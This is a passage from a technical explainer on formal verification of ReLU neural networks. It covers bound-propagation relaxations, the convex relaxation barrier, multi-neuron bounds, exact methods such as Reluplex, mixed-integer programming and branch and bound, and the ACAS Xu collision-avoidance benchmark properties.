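Together they confine the pair (z, h) to a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). This is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph. A region is convex if it includes the straight line between any two of its points. The triangle relaxation keeps both extreme lower lines, so there is no slope to choose. Xu and colleagues note that, for fixed limits l and u, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program.

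Adjusting the slopes can give a tighter bound than a linear program, because it can also tighten the limits. Suppose the further neuron above outputs h3 = ReLU(h1 − h2). With CROWN's slopes of 1, its pre-activation has the limits −3 and 3. A linear program that takes these limits as given allows h3 to reach (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5. With slopes of 0, the limits become −2 and 2, and the bound on h3 falls to 2, the neuron's true maximum. Solving linear programs for every neuron can also tighten the limits, but it takes far longer. Xu and colleagues designed their method to run on graphics processors, which handle many neurons at once.

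α-CROWN remains central to the field. According to LeCates and Wu, the two leading programs at the 2024 and 2025 verification competitions both relied on it. One of them, α,β-CROWN, entered again in 2026, and Ladner and colleagues describe it as still built on CROWN and α-CROWN. Most of the recent progress at this level is in engineering. On problems from the 2025 competition, Luna produced bounds as tight as those of the standard α-CROWN software or tighter, and took less time overall.

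### Zonotopes and star sets

Some verifiers carry a geometric shape forwards through the network instead of substituting backwards. If the lower line has the same slope as the upper one, the two lines enclose a parallelogram. In the running example, h1 then lies between z1/2 and z1/2 + 1, which one can write as

h1 = z1/2 + 1/2 + e1/2,

where e1 is an unknown number between −1 and 1. Doing the same for h2 gives y = x1 + 1 + e1/2 + e2/2, so y lies between −1 and 3. A set of this kind, made of a centre plus fixed vectors that each have an unknown multiplier between −1 and 1, is a zonotope. It is quick to compute because every layer only has to update the vectors and add a new unknown for each unstable neuron.

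A star set also allows linear inequalities between the unknowns, so it can record all three sides of each neuron's triangle, but the verifier must solve a linear program whenever it needs a limit. In the example, the star set gives a range from 0 to 3. None of these shapes gives an upper limit below 3.

### The convex relaxation barrier

The bound stays inexact because an impossible combination of values satisfies every constraint. When x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, both pre-activations are 1, so both hidden neurons output 1. But the upper line of each triangle is 1.5 at z = 1, so the constraints also allow both neurons to output 1.5, which gives y = 3. The triangle is already the smallest convex region for one neuron, so any convex method that relates each neuron's output only to its own pre-activation must also allow this point if it starts from the same limits. Such methods are called single-neuron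 relaxations.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang et al., 2019) shows that many apparently different verifiers share this limit. Some of these verifiers solve a dual problem, in which they assign a penalty to each violation of the network's equations and search for the penalties that prove the best bound. The paper proves that, for ReLU and most other common activation functions, the best penalties give exactly the same bound as the best single-neuron relaxation.

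To measure how much this matters, they computed the limits for every neuron in a network by linear programming, then solved a final linear program for the output. This gives the tightest bound that any single-neuron relaxation can reach. The experiments used more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

The table shows some of their results for a classifier of handwritten digits with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The attack column gives the percentage of test images that the network gets wrong, either as they are or after an attack changes each pixel by at most ε. The last two columns give the percentage for which the method could not prove that the network gives the right answer. Exact search had an hour per image and did not always finish, so some entries are ranges.

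| Training | ε | Attack succeeds | Exact search | Best single-neuron relaxation | Fast linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.1% | 10.2–13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On adversarial images | 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| On the relaxation's own bounds | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

In the first row, exact search left at most 13.5% of the images unproved, but the best single-neuron relaxation left 26.4%. So for about 13% of the images, the network is safe but no single-neuron relaxation can prove it. In the third row, this share is at least 27%. These comparisons are stronger evidence of the relaxation's limits than the gap between the relaxation and the attack, since an attack can fail to find an error that exists.

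Salman and colleagues also compared the distance up to which each method could prove robustness with the distance at which an attack succeeded. They tested only ten images from each of two datasets because the test required so much computation. On handwritten digits, the attack distance was 1.5 to 5 times the proved distance for networks trained in the ordinary way or on adversarial images. On small colour photographs, it was 1.5 to 2 times the proved distance.

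The last row of the table shows that the barrier matters much less for a network trained with the relaxation in mind, as was also true for intervals in the last section. The barrier is a serious obstacle for someone who has to verify a finished network without changing it.

### What each relaxation can represent

Relaxations also differ in which functions they can bound exactly, meaning that at least one network computing the function has exact bounds for every box of inputs. Among functions of one input made of finitely many straight pieces, intervals can exactly bound those that never switch between rising and falling, as the last section reported. Baader and colleagues prove that CROWN's lines and the triangle relaxation can also exactly bound every such function that bends only upwards or only downwards, like |x| or 1 − |x|.

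A designer can build a function that bends upwards by adding a ReLU at each bend, and can choose whether each one faces left or right. Ten bends allow 1,024 combinations, and the triangle relaxation is exact for all of them. If the lower slope is always 0, the bounds are exact only when each ReLU faces away from the function's lowest point.

All single-neuron relaxations are inexact for some functions of only two inputs. One example is max(x1, x2), which equals x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). When both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the upper line for the ReLU is (x1 − x2 + 1)/2, which bounds the function by (x1 + x2 + 1)/2. This bound reaches 1.5, although the true maximum is 1.

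Baader and colleagues prove that every other ReLU network for this function has the same problem. A finite network's neurons switch on or off along finitely many lines in the input plane, so near some point where x1 = x2, the only such line is the diagonal. Inside a small enough box around that point, every neuron either never switches or switches exactly on the diagonal. Such a network is no easier to bound than one with a single ReLU of x1 − x2. The only network of that form that computes the maximum is the one above, so a rescaled version of the same overestimate must appear.

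This theorem has limited practical importance because the box in question can be tiny. On a box of side s along the diagonal, the network above overestimates by only s/2. The approximation theorem for intervals also applies to the triangle relaxation, which is tighter, so some network for the maximum has errors as small as desired. The theorem matters more because it shows that single-neuron relaxations can be inexact even for a function as simple as max(x1, x2), whose maximum over a box is trivial to find by hand.

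### Bounding neurons together

The impossible point in the running example disappears if the verifier considers both neurons at once. Their pre-activations z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 can each reach 2, but never together. As the inputs range over their square, the pair (z1, z2) fills a diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). At these corners h1 + h2 equals 2, 2, 0 and 0, which is also the value of 1 + (z1 + z2)/2. Since h1 + h2 bends only upwards as z1 and z2 vary, it cannot rise above that expression anywhere inside the diamond. So

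h1 + h2 ≤ 1 + (z1 + z2)/2 = x1 + 1,

and y is at most 2. This is exact, and it proves that the network is safe.

The improvement comes entirely from the diamond's shape. If the verifier recorded only that z1 and z2 each lie between −2 and 2, the corner (2, 2) would remain possible and the joint bound would be no better than separate ones.

*Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019) introduced k-ReLU, the first general method of this kind. It approximates up to k unstable neurons of a layer jointly, which captures dependencies between their pre-activations. A larger k gives tighter bounds but requires more computation.

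*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) also gets past the barrier, while still treating neurons one at a time. It bounds each neuron in terms of all the values that enter it instead of only their weighted sum. In the running example, because x1 is at most 1, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) is at most 1 + x2 and h2 is at most 1 − x2. Adding these bounds gives y ≤ 2. In experiments, a fast algorithm based on such inequalities outperformed the strongest method that the barrier permits.

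For max(x1, x2), this approach gives a tighter bound than k-ReLU. The network has only one unstable neuron, so k-ReLU has no others to combine it with and still gives a bound of 1.5. Bounding that neuron in terms of its inputs gives ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2, so the bound on the maximum becomes exactly 1.

### Why joint bounds are not exact either

Considering two neurons together gives a better bound than considering one, but even a relaxation that covers a whole layer is not exact. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove this in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, and they checked all their proofs with Lean, a program for verifying mathematics.

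Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1 and a first hidden layer whose outputs are

u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5)

u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5).

The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|. The pair (u1, u2) can be (2, 0) or (0, 2), but whenever both values are positive their sum is at most 1, so the smallest possible output is 1. Any convex region that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2), however tight, also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the output would be 0. Constraints on later layers don't exclude that point either, because each connects only neighbouring layers. The verifier's lower bound on the output is therefore at most 0, which is at least 1 below the true minimum, and multiplying the output weights by a large number can make this error arbitrarily large.

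Treating several layers together does not solve the problem. Mao and colleagues insert layers into the middle of the network that pass their values on unchanged. The network still computes the same function, but a relaxation that covers, say, 90% of its layers at a time can no longer connect the inputs directly with the final layers. The same argument works for any fixed share below 100%. A relaxation that covers all the layers is exact, but computing it is no easier than solving the original problem.

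One of the two remedies Mao and colleagues describe is to add neurons that clip the output to its true range without changing the function. In the running example, 2 − ReLU(2 − y) equals y as long as y never exceeds 2, and the best layer-by-layer relaxation gives the exact maximum for the clipped network. This doesn't work as a method of proof, because one must already know the maximum. With a wrong guess, the clipped network may compute a different function.

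They present this result as an advantage of joint bounds over single-neuron ones, but for one fixed set of inputs, clipping tightens even interval bounds. Intervals put y between 0 and 4, so ReLU(2 − y) lies between 0 and 2, and so does the clipped output. Baader and colleagues' theorem concerns networks whose bounds are exact on every box, a much stronger requirement. The function max(x1, x2) illustrates the advantage better. Bounding its one neuron by both inputs is exact on every box, and no single-neuron relaxation achieves that with any network that computes the function.

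The other remedy is to split the admissible set into pieces. The best layer-by-layer relaxation is exact on a piece if the values that piece produces at each layer form a convex set. In the example with u1 and u2, dividing the input square according to which of the two neurons are on is enough. This puts (2, 0) and (0, 2) in different pieces, so (1, 1) no longer appears, and the smallest bound over all the pieces is 1.

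Splitting makes single-neuron bounds exact too, but they may need more pieces than joint bounds. Mao and colleagues compare procedures that divide a problem until the bounds are certain to be exact. With single-neuron bounds, splitting continues until no piece contains an unstable neuron. Joint bounds never need more pieces than this in the worst case, and for one family of networks they need exponentially fewer. This doesn't establish that joint bounds save time in practice, because each one takes more computation. A safety proof can also stop before the bounds are exact, as soon as they show that the output stays within the safe limit.

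### Multi-neuron methods in 2026

The main practical difficulty is deciding which neurons to combine. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, combine only two or three at a time and use ordinary linear bounds for the rest. Their program scores the unstable neurons by how much they seem to loosen the output bound and picks the highest-scoring from a single layer. To compute joint inequalities for them, it considers each combination of on and off separately and keeps the loosest result, which is valid in every case. The number of inequalities in each family grows quickly with the size of the group, from 4 for two neurons to 20 for three and 72 for four.

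One example of the method uses a network with two inputs and five hidden neurons, whose output must never be negative. DeepPoly can prove only that the output is at least −0.15. Eight joint inequalities for two of the neurons raise this lower bound to 0.1, which completes the proof. Adding inequalities for a second pair of neurons gives the same bound but takes longer.

Shmuel and Katz added their method to Marabou, a verifier that searches through cases, and tested it on 344 local robustness questions about handwritten-digit classifiers. They changed only how Marabou calculated bounds at the start of the search. With a limit of 235 minutes per question, Marabou solved 202 when it started from DeepPoly's bounds and 301 when it started from the partial joint bounds. When it computed joint bounds for nearly all neurons, it solved only 94, mostly because the calculation took too long.

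The gain was uneven. One eight-layer network accounts for 65 of the 99 additional solutions, and on another network the number solved did not change. Many easy questions took longer because the extra inequalities added unnecessary work. On one group of 36 questions, joint bounds for nearly all neurons solved all 36, while the partial method solved 29 and DeepPoly solved 10. Shmuel and Katz tested all three approaches inside Marabou, so the results don't show how the method would compare with α,β-CROWN.

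α,β-CROWN has its own way of going beyond single neurons. Ladner and colleagues list two components, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, that add cutting planes to the bound calculation. These are extra linear inequalities, often involving several neurons, that remove impossible points like the one with h1 = h2 = 1.5. The program combines them with a search through cases, since no fixed convex relaxation is exact for every network.

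## How does a verifier reach an exact answer?

The bounds in the last section are inexact because of unstable neurons, and a verifier can remove the error by treating the two states of each one separately. A neuron is on if its pre-activation z is at least 0 and off if z is at most 0. Once every unstable neuron has a fixed state, the whole network is linear. The running example has four cases, one for each expression in the formula for y in Section 1:

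| h1 | h2 | y | Largest possible y |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2·x1 | 2 |
| on | off | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| off | on | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

No case exceeds the limit of 2.5. The same approach works for deeper networks. Fixing the state of each neuron in the first layer makes the second layer's pre-activations linear in the inputs, fixing the states in the second layer does the same for the third, and so on. The conditions that put each neuron in its state are then linear inequalities, so each case is a linear program that standard software can solve exactly.

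A verifier can therefore reach an exact answer by checking finitely many cases, but n unstable neurons can produce 2^n of them, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 neurons. Every practical exact method is designed to resolve large groups of cases at once.

### Reluplex

Reluplex builds on the simplex method, which tracks a value and a permitted range for every variable. The simplex method keeps all the equations true but allows values outside their ranges, then corrects those values one at a time. If a value is out of range and no other variable can be adjusted to bring it back, the problem has no solution.

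Katz and colleagues represent each ReLU by two variables, z and h, and let the condition h = max(0, z) fail temporarily. Their program restores the condition by changing either z or h.

Suppose we want to know whether y can reach 1.5 in the running example. All variables start at 0, so y is too low. The program might first raise y and h1 to 1.5. This violates the first ReLU, because z1 is still 0, so the program raises z1 to 1.5 as well. Since z1 = x1 + x2 and neither reading can exceed 1, it sets x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5. Now z2 is 0.5 while h2 is still 0. Raising h2 to 0.5 satisfies the second ReLU and brings y to 2. All the conditions now hold, so (1, 0.5) is an answer, and the program found it without considering any cases.

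If we ask whether y can reach 2.5, no solution exists, and repairing one ReLU keeps breaking the other. Reluplex therefore splits the problem after repairing the same ReLU five times, into one case with that neuron on and one with it off.

The program also tightens the ranges of its variables as it runs, which can show that other neurons are always on or always off. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to determine the rest. With 300 ReLUs, 30 splits in a row can produce about a billion cases, far fewer than 2^300.

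A verifier can use contradictions to skip unnecessary work. Suppose that after eight nested splits, a variable's lower limit exceeds its upper limit, and the verifier traces this to the fifth split. It can then undo splits six to eight at once, without trying the alternatives to each.

### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. To describe a ReLU with limits l < 0 < u exactly, one adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1 and writes

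h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

In the running example both neurons have the limits −2 and 2, so the last two conditions become h ≤ 2a and h ≤ z + 2(1 − a). If a = 1, the last condition becomes h ≤ z, which together with h ≥ z gives h = z, and the neuron is on. If a = 0, h ≤ 2a becomes h ≤ 0, which together with h ≥ 0 gives h = 0, and the neuron is off. The solver then maximises h1 + h2 subject to these conditions and the limits on the inputs.

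General-purpose solvers begin by letting a take any value between 0 and 1. Adding the two upper conditions gives 2h ≤ z + 2, or h ≤ z/2 + 1, which is the upper line of the triangle relaxation. So the first bound is again 3, reached at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 with a = 0.75 for both neurons. The solver then tries a1 = 0 and a1 = 1 separately.

The limits l and u have to come from one of the faster methods, and loose limits weaken the bound on y. If the limits were −4 and 4, the first bound on y would be 5.

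Katz and colleagues tested the commercial solver Gurobi on eight simple questions about two aircraft networks. It solved three without needing to split, in about a second each, but timed out after four hours on the other five, which required splitting. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds. Mixed-integer programming is still useful for small networks, and Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN uses it for them, with limits from α-CROWN.

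### Branch and bound

Most current verifiers use branch and bound. The verifier keeps a list of open cases, starting with the whole problem, and bounds the output in each. If the bound proves a case safe, every smaller case inside it is safe too, and the verifier removes it from the list. Otherwise, the verifier splits the case in two and puts both parts on the list. If the list becomes empty, the network is safe.

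In the running example, the bound for the whole problem is 3, so the verifier splits on h1.

- With h1 off, y equals h2, which is at most 2. This case closes.
- With h1 on, y is at most (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1, which is still 3 when x1 = x2 = 1. The verifier has to split this case on h2.
- With both on, y = 2·x1, which is at most 2. This case closes.
- With h1 on and h2 off, y = x1 + x2, which is also at most 2. This case closes.

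The three closed cases prove that y never exceeds 2.5. The verifier closed the first case without splitting it into h2 on and h2 off, so it needed three cases instead of four. On larger networks, skipping splits this way can eliminate a huge number of cases.

Whenever a bound fails, the verifier also gets a candidate counterexample, the input at which the linear bound is worst. Li and colleagues find this candidate by setting each input variable to one end of its range, depending on the sign of its coefficient, and then run it through the real network. If the network's output violates the property, the search ends with "unsafe". In the case with h1 on, the candidate is (1, 1), where the real command is only 2, so the counterexample is spurious and the search continues.

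### Splitting the inputs instead

A verifier can also split the admissible set. In the running example, halving the range of x1 gives a bound of about 1.33 for the left half and 2.67 for the right half. Halving the right half gives bounds of 1.8 and 2.4, so three boxes are enough.

Halving the boxes works here because the limit, 2.5, is above the true maximum, 2. If the limit were 2, halving would never finish, because x1 − x2 can be positive or negative in any box around the corner (1, 1), however small. h2 therefore remains unstable, and the linear bound stays above 2. Splitting on the neurons instead gives a bound of exactly 2.

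*Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) describes the same problem for a network that computes the larger of two inputs. The paper's program, DCut, cuts the box along the line where a neuron switches, which settles this example with a single split. DCut needed fewer cases than ReluVal, which halves boxes, on 94% of the questions about the aircraft networks. On one question, it needed 64 cases, compared with 33,000 for ReluVal. But DCut was faster on only 12% of the questions, because it solves linear programs for every cut.

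Input splitting suits networks with few inputs. An image has thousands of inputs, and Li and colleagues consider splitting them computationally intractable, so verifiers of image classifiers split on neurons. According to Ladner and colleagues, the verifier PyRAT splits inputs on smaller problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, while CORA combines both kinds of split.

### Multipliers for the split conditions

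A neuron split adds a condition such as x1 + x2 ≥ 0. Linear programs can include this condition, but they are slow to solve, and CROWN's backward substitution leaves it out. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) includes it with almost no extra computation.

Suppose that commands below −1 were also forbidden, so that the verifier needs a lower bound on y. With both neurons on, y = 2·x1, which falls to −2 at the left edge of the square. But the neurons cannot both be on there, since that requires x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0. Subtracting multiples of these two non-negative quantities can only lower the result, so

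y ≥ 2·x1 − β1·(x1 + x2) − β2·(x1 − x2)

for any β1 and β2 that are not negative. With both set to 1, the right-hand side is 0, the true minimum.

β-CROWN gives every split neuron such a multiplier and adjusts the multipliers by gradient ascent, together with the slopes α. As with the slopes, the search can stop at any time and the bound remains valid. If the neurons' limits are fixed, the best slopes and multipliers give the same bound as a linear program with the split conditions.

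The verifier can also use the multipliers to detect empty cases. Suppose a third neuron has the pre-activation x1 − 0.5, and consider the case where it is on while h1 and h2 are off. The last two conditions imply x1 ≤ 0, so no input belongs to this case. The case requires −(x1 + x2), −(x1 − x2) and 2(x1 − 0.5) to be nonnegative, so the verifier can add t times their sum to the upper bound on y for any t ≥ 0. Their sum is −1, so this lowers the bound by t. Since t can be arbitrarily large, the bound falls without limit, which is possible only if the case is empty. Wang and colleagues prove that branch and bound with β-CROWN is complete. Branch and bound with CROWN alone is incomplete because CROWN can't detect empty cases.

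β-CROWN was tested on 100 questions about a small image classifier, with an hour allowed for each. An earlier branch-and-bound program that relied on linear programs took 2,368 seconds on average, examined about 1,000 cases and ran out of time on 36% of the questions. β-CROWN, using the same rule to choose which neurons to split, took 226 seconds, examined about 510,000 cases and ran out of time on 6%. It finished sooner because it processed cases faster, using a graphics processor to bound many of them at once.

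Many quick, loose bounds can also be more effective than a few tight ones. On a digit classifier with five layers of 100 neurons, plain CROWN proved 16% of test images robust. PRIMA, which bounds several neurons jointly, proved 51% in an average of 159 seconds. β-CROWN with branch and bound proved 69.9% in 102 seconds, although it first used mixed-integer programming to tighten the limits on some neurons. Attacks showed that at most 84.2% of the images could be proved robust by any method.

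### Reusing what a failed bound proved

A bound that fails to close a case may still prove part of it safe. In the running example, the first bound is y ≤ x1 + 2, which already shows that y is at most 2.5 wherever x1 ≤ 0.5. The verifier can discard that part of the square and continue with x1 between 0.5 and 1. Both pre-activations now lie between −0.5 and 2, the upper lines become steeper, and the new bound is

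y ≤ 0.8·(2·x1 + 1) ≤ 2.4.

This proves the network safe without any split at all.

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea throughout the search. Its "relaxed clipping" shrinks the input box to the smallest one that contains every input still in question, using a simple formula for each coordinate. Its "complete clipping" uses the inequality itself to tighten the limits on individual neurons, which is more precise but takes longer. The inequalities can come from failed output bounds, as here, or from neuron splits.

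On a benchmark about the stability of neural controllers, complete clipping cut the number of cases from 142 million to 5.3 million, but the time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds. On another benchmark, it halved the number of cases but nearly doubled the time, while relaxed clipping cut the time by about a quarter. Complete clipping is useful when the search would otherwise take far too long. For one drone controller, α,β-CROWN failed to finish in three days, with or without relaxed clipping, but finished in about 29 hours with complete clipping.

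### Cutting planes and learned conflicts

A closed case can also help elsewhere in the search. Suppose the verifier has closed the case where h3 and h1 are on and h2 is off, and the bound did not depend on h3. The combination of h1 on and h2 off is then harmless whatever h3 does. In terms of the 0/1 variables of mixed-integer programming, the verifier can add the inequality

a1 − a2 ≤ 0,

which rules out a1 = 1 with a2 = 0. This also applies in the half of the search where h3 is off. Dropping h3 from the list is essential, because an inequality that mentioned all three neurons would exclude only the case already closed.

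An inequality of this kind is a cutting plane, and it can tighten a bound even before the verifier splits on the neurons it involves. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) introduced GCP-CROWN, which extends β-CROWN to use any linear inequality, and took its cuts from a general mixed-integer solver. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) introduced BICCOS, which instead derives cuts from closed cases, an approach that works on networks too large for the earlier cutting-plane methods. In tests by Zhou and colleagues on 30 questions about image classifiers, at most 29 of which were provable, β-CROWN proved 20, BICCOS 25, and BICCOS with clipping 27.

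Programs for pure logic puzzles have long used a similar technique called conflict-driven clause learning. When a combination of choices fails, the program identifies which choices caused the failure and records a rule against combining them again. Ladner and colleagues describe NeuralSAT as combining this technique with bounds on the network. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, now learns from conflicts too.

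*Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026) describes a program that looks for such rules before the search begins. The program switches each unstable neuron on and off in turn, runs a quick bound calculation each time and records which other neurons are forced on or off as a result. For example, a neuron with the pre-activation x1 + x2 − 0.5 must be off whenever h1 is off. The program uses these rules to discard impossible cases and to shorten cuts.

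With a limit of 20 minutes per question, this raised the number of properties that Marabou proved about digit classifiers from 102 to 137, or 34%. On a set of text classifiers, the number proved rose from 242 to 266, but the number of counterexamples found fell from 596 to 575. Davis and Wu explain that the rules change the order of the search, so it may reach a counterexample later. In α,β-CROWN, which already had BICCOS, the rules added one to four proofs on each of four benchmarks.

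### Choosing what to split

A poor choice of neuron to split on can double the work. If a neuron has no effect on the bound, splitting on it first produces two copies of the same problem, and the verifier has to solve both. If the next split is also on such a neuron, the work doubles again.

One widely used rule, BaBSR, quickly estimates how much each split would improve the bound and picks the split with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) uses BaBSR to make a shortlist, then calculates the actual bounds for each split on the shortlist. In Wang and colleagues' experiment above, switching from BaBSR to FSB reduced the average number of cases from 510,000 to 208,000 and roughly halved the time.

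Li and colleagues instead choose the neuron whose upper line is furthest from its actual output at the spurious counterexample, weighted by the neuron's effect on the network's output. They give an example with one neuron whose pre-activation ranges from −2 to 18 and another whose pre-activation ranges from −4 to 4. If the counterexample puts them at 8 and 0, the first line is too high by 1 and the second by 2, so the second neuron is the better one to split, even though its range is narrower.

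On one image classifier, this rule needed an average of 8 splits, compared with 1,699 for BaBSR. On a wider classifier, the average rose from about 33,500 with BaBSR to 52,900 with this rule, although the median fell from 5 to 4. A few very hard questions dominate such averages, so a rule that helps on most questions can still raise the average by doing badly on those few.

In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) spend more effort on the first few choices of which neuron to split, because these affect every split below them. Their program shortlists 10 to 15 neurons and simulates two successive splits for each, then returns to a rule that needs less computation after the first five levels or rounds. In Marabou, the score favours splits that make progress on both sides. If a split settles p further neurons on one side and q on the other,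 its score is p·q/(p + q + 1). Settling five on each side scores 2.3, while settling nine on one side and one on the other scores 0.8.

The largest gain was on a benchmark of 235 questions about broad regions of inputs. Marabou with BaBSR solved 30 on its own and 47 with lookahead, though only 36 with several other lookahead settings. On digit classifiers, the number solved changed little and occasionally fell. In α,β-CROWN, whose usual rule already looks one step ahead, lookahead solved at most one more question per benchmark but made the proofs that needed a search 15–24% faster on average. The simulations waste time on easy questions. One easy question went from 0.22 seconds to 2.48, while a hard one went from 538 seconds to 66.

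A verifier can also save time by bounding fewer cases. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that each additional split almost always tightens the bound. Their program therefore splits on several neurons at once, without bounding the cases in between. If it has gone deeper than necessary, it searches back for the earliest point where the case closes. This reduced average verification time by 17–30%.

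### When there is no proof

If the verdict is "unsafe", engineers can use the counterexample to examine the fault or retrain the network. Many programs attack the network first, because a successful attack finds a counterexample much faster than a search does.

If time runs out, the verifier returns "unknown", but the unfinished search still gives a valid bound on the output, which is the weakest of the bounds for its current cases. In the running example, stopping after the first split would leave bounds of 2 and 3, which prove only that y is at most 3. A complete verifier can therefore also serve as an incomplete one, and its bound usually improves with more time.

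A third possibility is to describe which inputs are safe. The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that produce them, and preimage bounding encloses this set from inside or outside. Suppose that the limit in the running example were 1.5, so that the network is unsafe. The first bound, y ≤ x1 + 2, immediately proves every input with x1 ≤ −0.5 safe. The four linear cases give the complete answer, because y stays within the limit exactly when

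x1 ≤ 0.75, x1 + x2 ≤ 1.5 and x1 − x2 ≤ 1.5.

The remaining area, about 14% of the square, is unsafe. A designer could use this description to hand control to a backup system for readings in that region, which would not be possible with only one counterexample.

For larger networks, the exact preimage can consist of a huge number of pieces, so bounds are more practical. An upper bound on y identifies inputs that are certainly safe, a lower bound identifies those that are certainly unsafe, and further splitting narrows the gap between the bounds. Two entrants in the 2026 competition work with such sets. Ladner and colleagues report that NNV can construct the complete set of counterexamples when it runs an exact analysis, and that CORA repeatedly encloses the unsafe inputs to focus its search there.

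## What was proved about the aircraft collision-avoidance networks?

The standard test case for neural network verification is a family of 45 small networks that advise an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. Katz and colleagues proved the first properties of these networks in 2017, and some of the proofs took days. The best programs of 2026 settle each of the same questions in under half a minute. They have also found violations in networks that the 2017 tests left out.

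### The system

Large commercial aircraft carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. A newer system, ACAS X, uses a lookup table of advice computed in advance. Its designers model an encounter as a decision problem under uncertainty and calculate which advice best prevents collisions without causing needless alerts. In ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, the table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too much for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table. Together, the networks need less than 3 megabytes.

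Seven quantities describe an encounter:

- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), in feet
- θ, the direction in which the intruder lies, in radians anticlockwise from the aircraft's own heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, also in radians
- v_own and v_int, the speeds of the aircraft and the intruder, in feet per second
- τ, the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation, in seconds
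- the previous advisory

Each network handles one of nine values of τ, from 0 to 100 seconds, and one of five previous advisories, so its inputs are only the first five quantities.

The five outputs are scores for the possible advisories, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. "Clear of conflict" means that the aircraft can keep its course. Weak left and weak right call for a turn of 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right call for a turn of 3 degrees per second. Each network has six layers of 50 ReLU neurons between its inputs and outputs, for a total of 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 weights and biases.

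### The ten properties

Write C, WL, WR, SL and SR for the scores of clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Property 1 concerns a distant intruder that is much slower than the aircraft:

ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1,145, v_int ≤ 60.

The intruder is then more than ten miles away, in any direction. The property requires C ≤ 1,500, so the unsafe region is C > 1,500. Property 2 has the same admissible set and requires that C is not the highest of the five scores, because the highest score marks the worst advice.

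Property 3 concerns an intruder close ahead and flying towards the aircraft:

1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960.

Here the network must not advise clear of conflict. The unsafe region consists of the outputs for which

C ≤ WL, C ≤ WR, C ≤ SL and C ≤ SR.

Property 8 applies to a single network, the one for a previous advisory of weak left and a τ of 100 seconds. It covers cases where the intruder is behind the aircraft, to its right, and flying in almost the same direction. The network must advise either clear of conflict or weak left. It violates the property if its score for weak right, strong left or strong right is lower than its scores for both clear of conflict and weak left.

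The table lists all ten properties, with the outcomes and running times that Katz and colleagues reported for Reluplex. The times exclude runs that timed out.

| Property | Requirement | Networks | Outcome in 2017 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, slow intruder: C is at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 109.6 |
| 2 | Distant, slow intruder: C is not the highest score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23.0 |
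| 3 | Intruder close ahead and approaching: not clear of conflict | 42 | 42 proved | 7.8 |
| 4 | Slower intruder close ahead, flying the same way: not clear of conflict | 42 | 42 proved | 3.5 |
| 5 | Near intruder approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| 6 | Distant intruder, not ahead: clear of conflict | 1 | proved | 50.1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
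| 8 | Large vertical separation after weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | violated | 11.1 |
| 9 | Near intruder after weak right: strong left | 1 | proved | 27.7 |
| 10 | Distant intruder on the left: clear of conflict | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

Reluplex checked 171 pairs of a property and a network. It proved the property for 130 pairs, reported counterexamples for 36 and left 5 undecided. The completed runs took about ten days of computing. Property 1 alone needed 1.5 million splits. The search reached a depth of 69 splits on property 8 and was shallower, on average, on the others.

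Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness on one of the networks, at five arbitrary inputs. At three of them, the advisory stayed the same for every change of up to δ = 0.1. At the other two, the largest safe δ was between 0.025 and 0.05. Larger regions took much longer to verify. At one input, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1.

### From days to seconds

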